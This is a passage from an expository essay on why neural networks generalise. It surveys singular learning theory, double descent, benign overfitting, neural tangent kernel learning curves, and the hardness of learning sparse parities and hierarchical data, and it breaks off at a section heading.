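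The theorems are about sampling from the posterior, which SGD does not do. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect methods like SGD to prefer singular solutions. The online introduction calls this the biggest source of doubt. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls its connection with SGD conjectural.

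Defenders reply that SGD and Bayesian inference are closer than they look. *Math for AI safety* cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. But an approximation may not preserve the preference for a small λ. Gradient descent also samples the posterior if we add the right amount of random noise to each step, and SGD already has noise from its small batches. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like such a sampler if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the parameters, but in real networks it isn't. For example, when a network fits all its training data almost perfectly, the gradients nearly vanish and so does the noise.

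One defender expects that the posterior probabilities of different regions will still largely determine where SGD goes, but accepts that nobody has shown this yet. Mingard and colleagues found correlations that are some evidence for it, but they measured the volumes of whole functions, not λ.

Critics also doubt that the free-energy formula is accurate for realistic amounts of data. It omits terms that grow more slowly than ln n, and in a network with millions of weights these could be larger than λ ln n. With 50,000 examples, ln n is only about 10.8, so if λ differs by 1,000 between two regions, the λ ln n term differs by about 10,800. If the omitted terms differed by 0.01 per weight, the difference for 9 million weights would be 90,000.

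The defenders reply that every approximation of this type has the same problem, that physicists use them successfully, and that only experiments can show when they work. They add that Watanabe's textbooks contain examples where the effects appear at moderate n. The critics think theory could also show when the approximations work, and guess that networks usually start to generalise before λ ln n becomes the dominant term.

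Guess and check is a difficult case for the defenders. It accepts any network that classifies all the examples correctly, so small changes to the weights usually make no difference. The accepted networks fill a region of positive volume where the error is zero, so λ is zero for every function that has such a region. The free energy is then minus the logarithm of the function's volume, a constant that the formula omits, so the preference for simple functions under guess and check comes entirely from the omitted term. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' seven-input network, this constant ranges from about 4 for the most common function to 93 for the rarest, if Zipf's law holds throughout.

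Even a perfect match between SGD and the posterior would not explain why the functions that networks favour suit the data. Critics point out that the theory establishes a strong preference for some functions, but not that these functions are good ones. Defenders reply that, according to the theory, Bayesian learning with a very large model need not generalise poorly, and that knowing this earlier would have spared theorists years of confusion. They concede that showing generalisation is possible does not explain why it happens.

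The formula λ/n can give a small value whether a network's predictions are useful or useless, as random labels show. A network of fixed size cannot memorise an unlimited number of random labels, so with enough data it minimises its loss by giving each of the ten categories a probability of 1/10. Many weight settings do this, including all those with zeros in the final layer, so λ is fairly small. The formula then correctly predicts that the learner will soon do almost as well as possible, which here means guessing. To explain why networks classify photographs accurately, we must add that some region of weight space has both a small λ and a low loss on photographs, which is a claim about photographs as well as networks.

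## Can theory predict test error from measured structure in the data?

For linear models and kernel methods, theorists can measure how well the data suit the learner, rather than assume it, and use the result to predict test error. The calculations are simplest for regression, where the learner predicts a number and its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

### Double descent

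Suppose each input consists of p independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and each label is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². A learner chooses the weights that minimise training error on n = 100 examples. If p is more than 100, many weight vectors fit the examples exactly, and the learner takes the shortest, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero.

Even a perfect learner has an error of σ² on new examples. On average, the noise in the training labels adds σ² × p/(n − p − 1) to this when p is below n − 1, and σ² × n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1.

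| Inputs per example (p) | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise (in units of σ²) | 0.11 | 1.02 | 10 | 98 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

The noise does enormous harm when p is close to 100 and little when p is much smaller or larger. To see why, suppose there is a single training example, and its label is wrong by 1. If the example has only one input, equal to 0.01, a learner that fits the label gets the weight wrong by 100. With 100 inputs, the learner can spread the correction over all of them. They are almost never all close to zero at once, so the correction has a length of only about 0.1.

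Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors drew attention to double descent and named it in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then found it in deep networks, most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong. More data can make a model worse. With 110 inputs, increasing the training set from 50 to 100 examples raises the error added by noise from 0.85σ² to 11.1σ².

The second descent does not guarantee good predictions. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, the shortest weight vector that fits the examples recovers only about 10% of the true weights on average, because all the inputs vary equally and the fit does not favour the ones that matter. The noise is harmless, but the fit captures too little of the signal to predict well.

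### When is it harmless to fit noise?

A linear model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible if its inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler call this benign overfitting, and in 2020 they worked out the conditions for it when inputs behave roughly like Gaussian ones.

The conditions depend on the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances of the inputs along successive perpendicular directions. (Singular learning theory uses λ for something else.) Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the k largest:

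r_k = (Σ λᵢ) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the sums run over i > k. If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. If one has variance 1 and 999 others have variance 0.001, the ranks are only about 2 and 4.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least some constant times n. Up to constants, the noise then adds

σ² × (k*/n + n/R_k*)

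to the error. The k* largest directions behave like an ordinary regression with few parameters, which gives the first term. The other directions absorb the noise, and the second term is small if they are numerous enough. Bartlett and his co-authors prove a lower bound of the same form, so noise is harmless only if both terms are small. To ensure that the model also learns the signal, they require r₀ to be small compared with n.

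Suppose the inputs have 10 directions of variance 1 and 1,000 directions of variance 0.001, and the labels depend only on the first 10. With 100 examples, k* is 10 and R_k* is 1,000, so the noise adds roughly (10/100 + 100/1,000)σ², or 0.2σ², to the test error. The 1,000 small inputs act like the junk features that Zhou and colleagues studied, which absorb the noise in the training labels but barely affect predictions on new inputs.

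Many kinds of data fail these conditions. For example, if there are infinitely many directions and the variance along the i-th is proportional to 1/i², the noise adds an amount of order σ² to the test error, no matter how many examples there are.

### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but it is approximately linear if training barely moves them from their starting values w₀:

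f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for the input x. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler used these gradients to define the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀)

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. For example, the one-unit network v × max(0, ux) with u = v = 1 has gradient (2, 2) at x = 2 and (3, 3) at x = 3. The dot product of these gradients is K(2, 3) = 12, so a step on either input strongly affects the output for the other. The gradient is zero at any negative input, so training on positive inputs does not change the output there.

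Very wide networks can learn while their weights hardly move. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of N hidden units and divides by √N. If each unit's output changes by about 1/√N, its contribution to the total changes by about 1/N, and the N changes add up to order 1. With a million units, each unit's output needs to change by only about a thousandth. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) then stays almost fixed during training, and gradient descent with small steps on the squared error gives the same answer as kernel regression with that kernel.

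Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are also close to this linear regime during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use.

### Kernel learning curves

Theorists predict the test error of kernel regression by splitting the target function into the kernel's eigenmodes. These are functions of the inputs that take the place of the perpendicular directions in linear regression, and each has an eigenvalue λᵢ. The eigenmodes depend on the kernel and the distribution of inputs, but not on the labels.

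Abdulkadir Canatar, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived a formula for the expected test error in 2021, using methods from statistical physics. In 2023, Jamie Simon and another group of co-authors rewrote the result in terms of learnability, the average fraction of a mode that the learner recovers:

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

The threshold κ is the same for every mode. Without a ridge, which is a penalty on large weights, it takes the value that makes the learnabilities add up to the number of training examples:

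Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n

The learner recovers most of a mode whose eigenvalue is well above κ and little of a mode whose eigenvalue is well below it. Adding a ridge raises κ and makes the sum less than n.

In the earlier example, there are 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 of eigenvalue 0.001. With 20 training examples, κ must satisfy

10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.001 + κ) = 20

so it is about 0.091. The learnability is 0.92 for each large mode and 0.011 for each small one. The 10 large modes together use 9.2 of the 20 available units, and the 1,000 small modes share the other 10.8. A target in the first group is therefore about 92% learned, and one in the second group about 1%.

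If vᵢ is the size of the target's component in mode i, the expected test error is approximately

[n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²)] × [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²]

The second bracket contains the part of the target that the learner misses and the noise in the labels. The first bracket multiplies both, by 1.74 in the example, because the learner uses the wrong modes to fit part of what it cannot explain with the right ones. Without noise, a target of squared size 1 has a test error of 0.012 if it lies in the large modes and 1.70, worse than always predicting zero, if it lies in the small ones.

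The same formula gives double descent. This table is for a target of squared size 1 in the large modes, with a noise variance of 0.1.

| Training examples | Learnability, large modes | Learnability, small modes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 10.1 |

The noise barely raises test error with 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, almost as many as the 1,010 modes, fitting the noise requires very large weights, and test error peaks. A suitable ridge penalty would remove this peak.

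The sum rule is also a kind of no-free-lunch theorem, because changing the kernel can move learnability from one mode to another but cannot increase the total. If all 1,010 modes had the same eigenvalue, the learner would recover 2% of each.

### Do the predictions match real images?

The formula is an approximation because it treats the modes of real data as independent Gaussian quantities. But when Canatar and his co-authors tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves as the training set grew. They also explained that it is easier to tell 0 from 1 than 8 from 9 because more of the variation in the 0-and-1 labels lies in modes with large eigenvalues.

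The theory passes Shah's test because it predicts different test errors for true and random labels. The inputs, the kernel and the learnabilities are the same in both cases, but random labels spread evenly over all the modes instead of concentrating in the large ones. In the example with 20 training points, the expected error is 1.69 for an evenly spread target, compared with 0.012 for a target in the large modes. Researchers can measure the share of the labels' variation in each mode from the data, without training a network.

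However, measuring this structure takes many labels. To find the modes and the target's components, researchers usually apply the kernel to a large labelled dataset that includes the test images. The result explains the test error but does not predict it from the training set alone.

In 2025, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues used less information to predict learning curves for several common kernels on image datasets including SVHN and ImageNet. They needed two measurements, the covariance of the pixels and how much of the target consists of polynomials of each degree. They proved their approximation for Gaussian inputs and found that real images were often close enough to Gaussian for it to work. The second measurement still requires labels, because without them the theory could not distinguish true labels from random ones.

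Kernel theory may also explain scaling laws, the regular curves along which test loss falls as data or model size increases. Suppose the ith eigenvalue falls as a power of i, and the target's squared component along the ith mode falls as 1/i^(1+b). A learner with n examples then recovers roughly the first n modes. As long as b is not too large, the error comes mainly from the remaining modes and falls as n^(−b). With b = 0.5, four times as much data halves the error.

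### Networks that change their features

The predictions are for a fixed kernel, but most networks change how they represent their inputs during training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that linearised networks miss this feature learning and often need far more data than real ones. In 2022, Nikhil Vyas and colleagues found realistic image tasks on which test error fell faster with more data for ordinary networks than for the corresponding NTKs. Computing the kernel after a network had trained on a fixed number of examples did not close the gap.

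The sum rule shows how a fixed kernel can use data inefficiently. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the label is a quadratic function of one direction. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it gives the same eigenvalue to all 5,049 independent quadratic patterns. With 1,000 examples, it can recover at most 1,000/5,049, or about 20%, of each. But specifying the one relevant direction takes only 100 numbers, so a network that finds it could learn the function from much less data.

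Whether a network's features change during training depends partly on how its output is scaled. If the network divides the sum over its N hidden units by N instead of √N, each unit must change substantially to affect the output. Theorists call this the rich regime, as opposed to the lazy regime, in which features stay nearly fixed.

The difference also appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a student network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a teacher with three hidden units. Multiplying the student's output by 0.1 made its weights grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions. Multiplying the output by 30 left the weights almost unchanged, although the training loss still fell.

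There is no general formula for test error in the rich regime, but theorists can solve some simplified models. Andrew Saxe and colleagues did this in 2014 for deep linear networks with carefully chosen starting weights. These networks learn the patterns linking inputs to outputs in order, from strongest to weakest. This order could help generalisation if the signal is stronger than the noise, which again depends on the data.

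### Litman and Guo's theory

In May 2026, Litman and Guo proposed a theory of generalisation that allows the kernel to change substantially during training. They track the network's errors on all the training examples as a single list of numbers. Patterns of error that move the weights make up what they call the signal channel, and patterns that never move them during training make up the reservoir.

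Suppose the training set contains the same image twice, labelled 0 once and 1 once. The network must give both copies the same output. When that output is 0.5, the two errors push the weights equally in opposite directions and cancel out. The disagreement between the labels stays in the reservoir because no change to the weights can reduce it.

Litman and Guo prove that errors in the reservoir never affect predictions on test inputs, because training affects those predictions only by changing the weights, and these errors do not change the weights. The result holds for any data, including data with random labels, so by Shah's argument it cannot explain why a network generalises when trained on true labels.

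It also cannot explain benign overfitting, although Litman and Guo present it as part of the explanation. With squared error, the part of the error in the reservoir does not change during training. A network that reaches zero training error therefore had no error in the reservoir at the start, so it must have fitted any label noise through the signal channel.

They have a second version of the result for patterns that training reduces only slightly, but it does not help either. In their formula for linear models, training reduces every pattern the model can fit by an amount that approaches the same limit, so no slightly reduced patterns are left once the model has fitted everything. The reservoir therefore describes noise that the network has not yet fitted. Litman and Guo give an exact expression for the test error added by noise that a fixed kernel has already fitted, but whether this error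 is small depends on the spectrum, as in Bartlett and his co-authors' conditions.

Another theorem concerns the noise from training on small batches. A consistent gradient moves the predictions by an amount that grows with training time T, while random differences between batches largely cancel and add only about √T. But a wrong label in a fixed training set pushes the predictions in the same direction on every pass, so its effect need not cancel. To bound this effect, Litman and Guo assume that the relevant gradient on an example changes by only about 1/n when that example and one other in the training set are replaced. A network that memorises can violate this assumption, since its error on an example may be near zero if it trained on it and large otherwise.

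Litman and Guo split the test error into several parts. One part is small only if the network correctly carries labels over from training inputs to test inputs. They assume this match between the target and the network rather than deriving it from a property of real data. They prove that two networks can have identical training histories and still make different predictions on a new input, so some further assumption is necessary.

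In a separate theorem, Litman and Guo assume that the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface and that both the network and the true labels vary smoothly over it. This assumption could distinguish real labels from random ones, but the functions must be very smooth. If they have m bounded derivatives, the main bound on how much test outputs can vary once the training outputs are fixed shrinks as n^(−(m/d − 1/2)). With d = 10 and m = 6, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data. Litman and Guo acknowledge that it is useful mainly when d is small.

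The most practical result is a rule for ignoring noisy gradients. It asks whether a step based on the other examples in a batch would reduce the error on an example left out. The optimiser updates a weight only if

μ² > s²/(b − 1)

where μ and s² are the mean and variance of that weight's gradient over a batch of b examples. With 17 examples and a mean of 0.1, it updates the weight if the standard deviation is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

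Litman and Guo trained a small network to divide numbers modulo 97, using a quarter of the possible examples. Networks often fit the training set for this problem long before they can solve new cases, a delay known as grokking. With the new rule, the network reached 95% accuracy on held-out cases after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard optimiser. They also fine-tuned a small language model on human preferences, 30% of which they had reversed. Its accuracy at recognising the preferred answer rose from 56.6% to 64.1%.

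These results are good evidence that filtering noisy gradients can help, but weaker evidence for the theory, because its exact guarantee applies only on the first pass through the data, when each batch is independent of earlier training.

### A mechanics of learning?

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about theory as a whole. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. Researchers know the exact rule by which the weights change and can record every weight and output during training, so the main obstacle is the complexity of networks and natural data.

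Their case rests on five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of training settings, and behaviour that different networks share.

Some of the theory's predictions are precise. When a network trains on its whole dataset at once with step size η, the greatest curvature of the loss usually rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theory explains why the value is 2/η. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the weights overshoot by more each time if c is above 2/η. For example, if η is 0.1 and c is 21, the factor is −1.1. In real networks, these growing oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature.

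But this prediction concerns training, not test error. The best-known regularities in test error are the scaling laws, which researchers found by experiment. Simon and colleagues say that no existing theory can reliably predict their exponents from the data and the network's design. They list this among ten open problems, along with finding a theory that can describe natural data.

LawrenceC reviewed the paper on LessWrong and was not convinced by its central claim, arguing that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena that were already known. The main practical exception is maximal-update parameterisation, a set of rules for scaling up networks that lets engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a large one. LawrenceC points out that one can also derive the rules from toy models or by experiment. LawrenceC adds that a theory of average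 behaviour would still not reveal what algorithm a particular network has learned, so it would fall short of a theory of deep learning as a whole.

One commenter replied that theorists had made impressive progress on the learning process, and that their difficulty in explaining the largest models suggests they lack a theory of data. LawrenceC objected that data alone cannot explain generalisation, because a rock does not generalise however much data it receives. Both are right for kernels, where test error depends on both the eigenvalues and the target's components.

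However, no theory of natural data is yet as complete as the kernel formula. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to the paper, suggests that the closest attempt is the study of single-index models, in which the label depends on only one direction of the input, but it finds no existing theory of data satisfying. Other researchers study hierarchical models, which build inputs from parts made of smaller parts.

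A few days after the review, LawrenceC partly withdrew the criticism. LawrenceC had thought of infinitely wide networks mainly in terms of the NTK, and had credited the scaling rules to one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang. LawrenceC then learned from further reading that Yang had built on earlier studies of how signals pass through wide networks, and that other infinite-width limits do allow features to change. LawrenceC now thinks this research has made cumulative progress and predictions that later proved correct.

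LawrenceC still thinks that a theory of why overparameterised networks generalise is far from established, and that research on rich infinite-width networks does not address the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues or by Nagarajan and Kolter. Kernel learning curves do address Zhang and colleagues' puzzle, since they predict different test errors for true and random labels, but only for networks whose features stay nearly fixed.

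## When can gradient descent find a simple rule that exists?

Several of the theories discussed so far assume that a simple rule, such as a short program or a small network, describes the data. If a learner could try every simple rule, a modest number of examples would be enough to identify the right one. Gradient descent does not try every rule, and some simple rules are almost impossible for it to find.

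### Ten bits out of a hundred

Suppose each input is a list of 100 random bits. The label depends on only 10 of them. It is 1 if an odd number of those 10 bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse parity problem, and the learner knows everything about it except which 10 bits matter.

There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 bits from 100, so specifying one takes about 44 bits. Any two choices give different labels on exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits them all is less than one in a thousand.

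A computer checking a billion choices per second would finish in under five hours. If the label depended on 20 bits out of 1,000, about 150 examples would still identify the right choice, but the same computer would need about 10²⁵ years to check every choice. As the problem grows, the number of choices increases much faster than the number of examples needed.

Gradient descent improves its current rule a little at a time instead of checking every rule. This works only if a partly correct rule has a lower error than a completely wrong one, and in parity it doesn't. A learner that has found nine of the ten bits and predicts with their parity is right exactly half the time, because the tenth bit is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. Any other wrong set of bits gives the same accuracy.

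### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced a framework in 1998 that makes this difficulty precise. A statistical-query algorithm can request the average of some quantity over the data, such as how often the third bit equals the label, but it can't see individual examples. Each answer is accurate only to within a tolerance τ. A gradient is also an average over examples, and *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) notes that noisy versions of gradient descent fit this framework.

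If we write the bits and labels as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the relevant bits, and any two different parities are uncorrelated. So for any query with values between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all the possible parities add up to at most 1, and the query can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. If the true parity is not among these, the learner may get the same answer as it would for random labels, in which case it has ruled out at most 1/τ² parities.

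With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 choices, so the learner may need about 1.7 billion queries. A tolerance ten times smaller would cut the number of queries by a factor of 100, but each average would take 100 times as many examples to estimate. For k relevant bits out of n, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the requirement as on the order of nᵏ queries, although about k log n examples are enough to identify the rule.

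This limit applies to one type of algorithm, and others can solve the problem easily. If the bits and labels are 0s and 1s, each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in 100 unknowns, one for each bit. An unknown is 1 if its bit is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the answer from slightly more than 100 examples in about a million steps. It can do this because it uses the exact value of every example.

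Wrong labels make Gaussian elimination much less useful, because one false equation corrupts the others it is combined with. With 1,000 bits and 10% of labels wrong, the probability that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. Barak and colleagues report a widespread belief that, with even a little noise, every algorithm for learning a sparse parity needs a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this being true.

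### How networks learn small parities

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of up to 4 bits of a 30-bit input. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The error usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell suddenly.

The networks learned the answer gradually instead of finding it by luck. Random search would be most likely to succeed early, but none of a million runs finished much sooner than usual. The weights on the relevant bits also grew steadily while the error hardly changed. A network with random starting weights has a tiny correlation with every parity, which makes the gradient slightly larger for the relevant bits.

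This signal shrinks rapidly as the number of relevant bits grows. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) give its size as order d^(−(k−1)/2) for k relevant bits out of d. For 10 bits out of 100, that is 10⁻⁹, and detecting a signal that small takes about 10¹⁸ examples. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer network can learn such a rule from about this many examples, d^(k−1), using a variant of SGD that keeps only the sign of each gradient. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, but 10¹⁸ is still far more than 54.

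*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* proves that a wider network can partly make up for a shortage of data. With too little data and width, however, an overparameterised network can fit parity labels but predicts them on new inputs no better than guessing, much as it would with random labels.

### Small networks that are hard to learn

A ReLU network with 10 hidden units and 1,021 weights can compute the parity of 10 bits out of 100. A small network can therefore describe the data, as the theorems about randomly chosen networks require, so a large random network that fitted enough examples would probably predict well. But drawing random networks until one fitted the examples would take far too long.

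Some kinds of training might still learn parity. Abbe and colleagues point out that their query bounds do not apply to SGD that uses one example at a time, and that specially designed networks can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Such a network could presumably learn parity by carrying out Gaussian elimination. Cryptographic limits on learning also apply to these networks.

Suppose each input is labelled with the first bit of its encrypted form, using a secure cipher with a 128-bit key. A network of moderate size can compute every label correctly, because the cipher is a circuit of simple logic gates and ReLU units can imitate these. For two bits a and b, for example, max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only if both are 1. About 140 examples are enough to identify the key, because probably no other key fits them all. But an efficient learner that could predict the labels of new inputs would have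 broken the cipher.

The general theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples under every distribution of inputs, however the algorithm represents its answer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem comes from work by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1986, and *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) restates it.

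Finding the best network of a fixed size is computationally hard, but a learner can sometimes avoid this difficulty by training a larger network. The cryptographic theorem applies even when the learner's network is larger than the circuit that produced the labels. Theorists have also used the presumed difficulty of parity to prove hardness for agnostic learning. In agnostic learning, the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in the class, even if no function in the class fits the data. Barak and colleagues cite such results for both linear classifiers and neural networks.

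Some positive results hold for any distribution of inputs, but only for certain kinds of rule. *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2019) proved that SGD can train a wide ReLU network to do almost as well as the best smaller network with smooth activation functions. The number of examples needed hardly depends on the wide network's size, but it grows with a measure of how sharply the smaller network's output can vary. A sine wave can compute the parity of 10 bits out of 100 if it oscillates fast enough to change sign whenever one of those 10 bits changes. The measure then exceeds 10²¹, so the theorem does not guarantee that SGD can learn parity from a realistic amount of data.

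The assumption that a small network fits the data may therefore be enough for an idealised learner, but it is too weak to guarantee that training works in practice. Photographs and text must have some further property that parity and ciphers lack. Theorists have proposed several candidates, most of which require that a learner can detect parts of the rule in the data before it knows the whole rule.

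### Staircases and leaps

Let the inputs be +1 or −1 again, and compare two rules that depend on four unknown inputs out of d:

x₁x₂x₃x₄

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The first rule is a parity. The second is a staircase, which gradient descent can learn one input at a time. The network finds x₁ quickly because x₁ alone is correlated with the label. Once the network uses x₁, the term x₁x₂ makes x₂ easy to find, and so on for the later inputs.

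Abbe and colleagues measure this kind of structure by its leap. They write the rule as a sum of products and count how many new inputs each product introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts when the products are ordered to make it as small as possible. It is 4 for the parity above and 1 for the staircase. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the products introduce 1, 2 and 4 new inputs, so the leap is 4.

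They conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network trained on new data at every step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1. The table applies this to three rules that involve 10 of 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The kernel figures are lower limits.

| Rule | Leap | Examples, kernel method | Examples, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂…x₁₀ | 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
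| x₁…x₅ + x₁…x₁₀ | 5 | 10²⁰ | 10⁸ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁…x₁₀ | 1 | 10²⁰ | 100 |

A kernel method gains nothing from the staircase because its features are fixed, so finding x₁ does not make x₂ easier to find.

Theorists have proved parts of the conjecture. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d only if the leap is 1, and that a leap of 1 is enough, with rare exceptions. For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for certain rules with Gaussian inputs, provided the network is trained one layer at a time and its weights are kept within set limits. In an experiment with more ordinary training on 100 synthetic inputs, the error stayed flat before each leap and then dropped, as they predicted.

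A small leap is a better assumption than the existence of a small network because it excludes the parities that gradient descent cannot learn. But the theory requires the inputs to be independent and only a small, fixed number of them to be relevant. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, and the object's category rarely depends on just a few pixels. It is therefore unclear how to calculate a leap for CIFAR-10, let alone derive a test error from it.

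### Compositional sparsity

Danhofer and colleagues propose compositional sparsity, a property that a function can have however many inputs it depends on. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each use only a small, fixed number of values. The number of simpler functions may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs. To recognise a face, for example, a network might combine edges into eyes and mouths, and then combine those.

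This kind of sparsity explains why depth helps to represent a function. To approximate a suitable function of d inputs to accuracy ε, a deep network that matches the function's structure needs about d/ε² weights, while a network with one hidden layer may need about (1/ε)ᵈ. With 10 inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants, the deep network needs about 1,000 weights and the shallow one may need about 10 billion.

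But compositional sparsity does not separate learnable functions from unlearnable ones. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, because a computer can calculate it with a modest number of two-input logic gates. Ciphers are therefore compositionally sparse, and so is the parity of 10 bits, which takes only nine gates. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that this property is not enough for efficient learning.

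Showing the learner intermediate results can help. Suppose each parity example also includes the running parity after two relevant bits, then three, and so on up to ten. Only 4,950 pairs of bits could produce the first result, and each later result adds one bit, for which there are at most 98 candidates. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that text helps language models in this way, because people often write down the steps of their reasoning. This is plausible, but nobody yet knows how many intermediate steps a learner needs.

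Hierarchy can even make learning harder. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, studied functions built in layers, like a tree, from independent inputs. One example takes the majority of three bits, then the majority of three such majorities, and so on. If we redraw each bit with probability 0.1, the old and new values of a single majority have a correlation of 0.86. After ten levels, the correlation is 0.17. Simple functions of the inputs therefore predict the output poorly.

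This decay provably occurs for yes-or-no functions in general, provided that every function in the tree is sufficiently far from linear. For deep trees of this kind, agnostic learning with statistical queries can take more than any polynomial number of queries. The result shows that hierarchy alone cannot be the missing assumption, although it does not cover data whose inputs are related, such as photographs.

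### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced artificial data in which a hierarchy does make learning easier. The data come from the random hierarchy model, which starts with a label and replaces it with one of m possible groups of s high-level features. It then replaces each feature with one of m possible groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, so the final input has sᴸ features. The rules are random, except that no group can come from two different features.

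The alternatives for one feature are synonyms, since swapping them never changes the label. A network that recognises synonyms can replace each group of s symbols with a single symbol, which makes the input s times shorter, then repeat this at the next level.

In experiments, deep networks needed about n_c × mᴸ examples, where n_c is the number of labels, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. With eight labels, eight synonyms, pairs of features and three levels, that is 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible inputs. Two-layer networks, tested on smaller hierarchies, needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples.

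The formula comes from estimating when synonyms become detectable. Two synonyms are equally likely to accompany any given label, while groups that are not synonyms usually differ in this likelihood. Relative to the average, these differences are about √(mv/mᴸ), where v is the number of features at each level. With P training examples, the random error in estimating them is about √(n_c mv/P). The error equals the difference when P = n_c mᴸ, which is about where the networks stopped responding to swaps between synonyms.

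As a check, Cagnetta and colleagues constructed hierarchies in which every group was equally common with every label, of which parity is the simplest case. Deep networks usually did little better than guessing on these hierarchies, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The original hierarchies are therefore learnable because small parts of the input correlate with the label.

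Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such hierarchies from about mᴸ examples, ignoring smaller factors. They train one layer at a time to predict the label from a single group of features. Each layer learns the probability of each label given that group. These probabilities are the same for all synonyms, so the next layer receives nearly identical inputs for them. The proof assumes that the designer knows s and that groups that are not synonyms differ by a minimum amount at every level. It does not cover ordinary training of all layers together, and it does not prove the conjecture that shallow networks fail.

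The evidence from real images is limited. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 has three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, which means a network would need 1,250 to 33,750 examples. This is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose these values because they seemed reasonable, and a fourth level would raise the upper figure to about 500,000.

### A test on text

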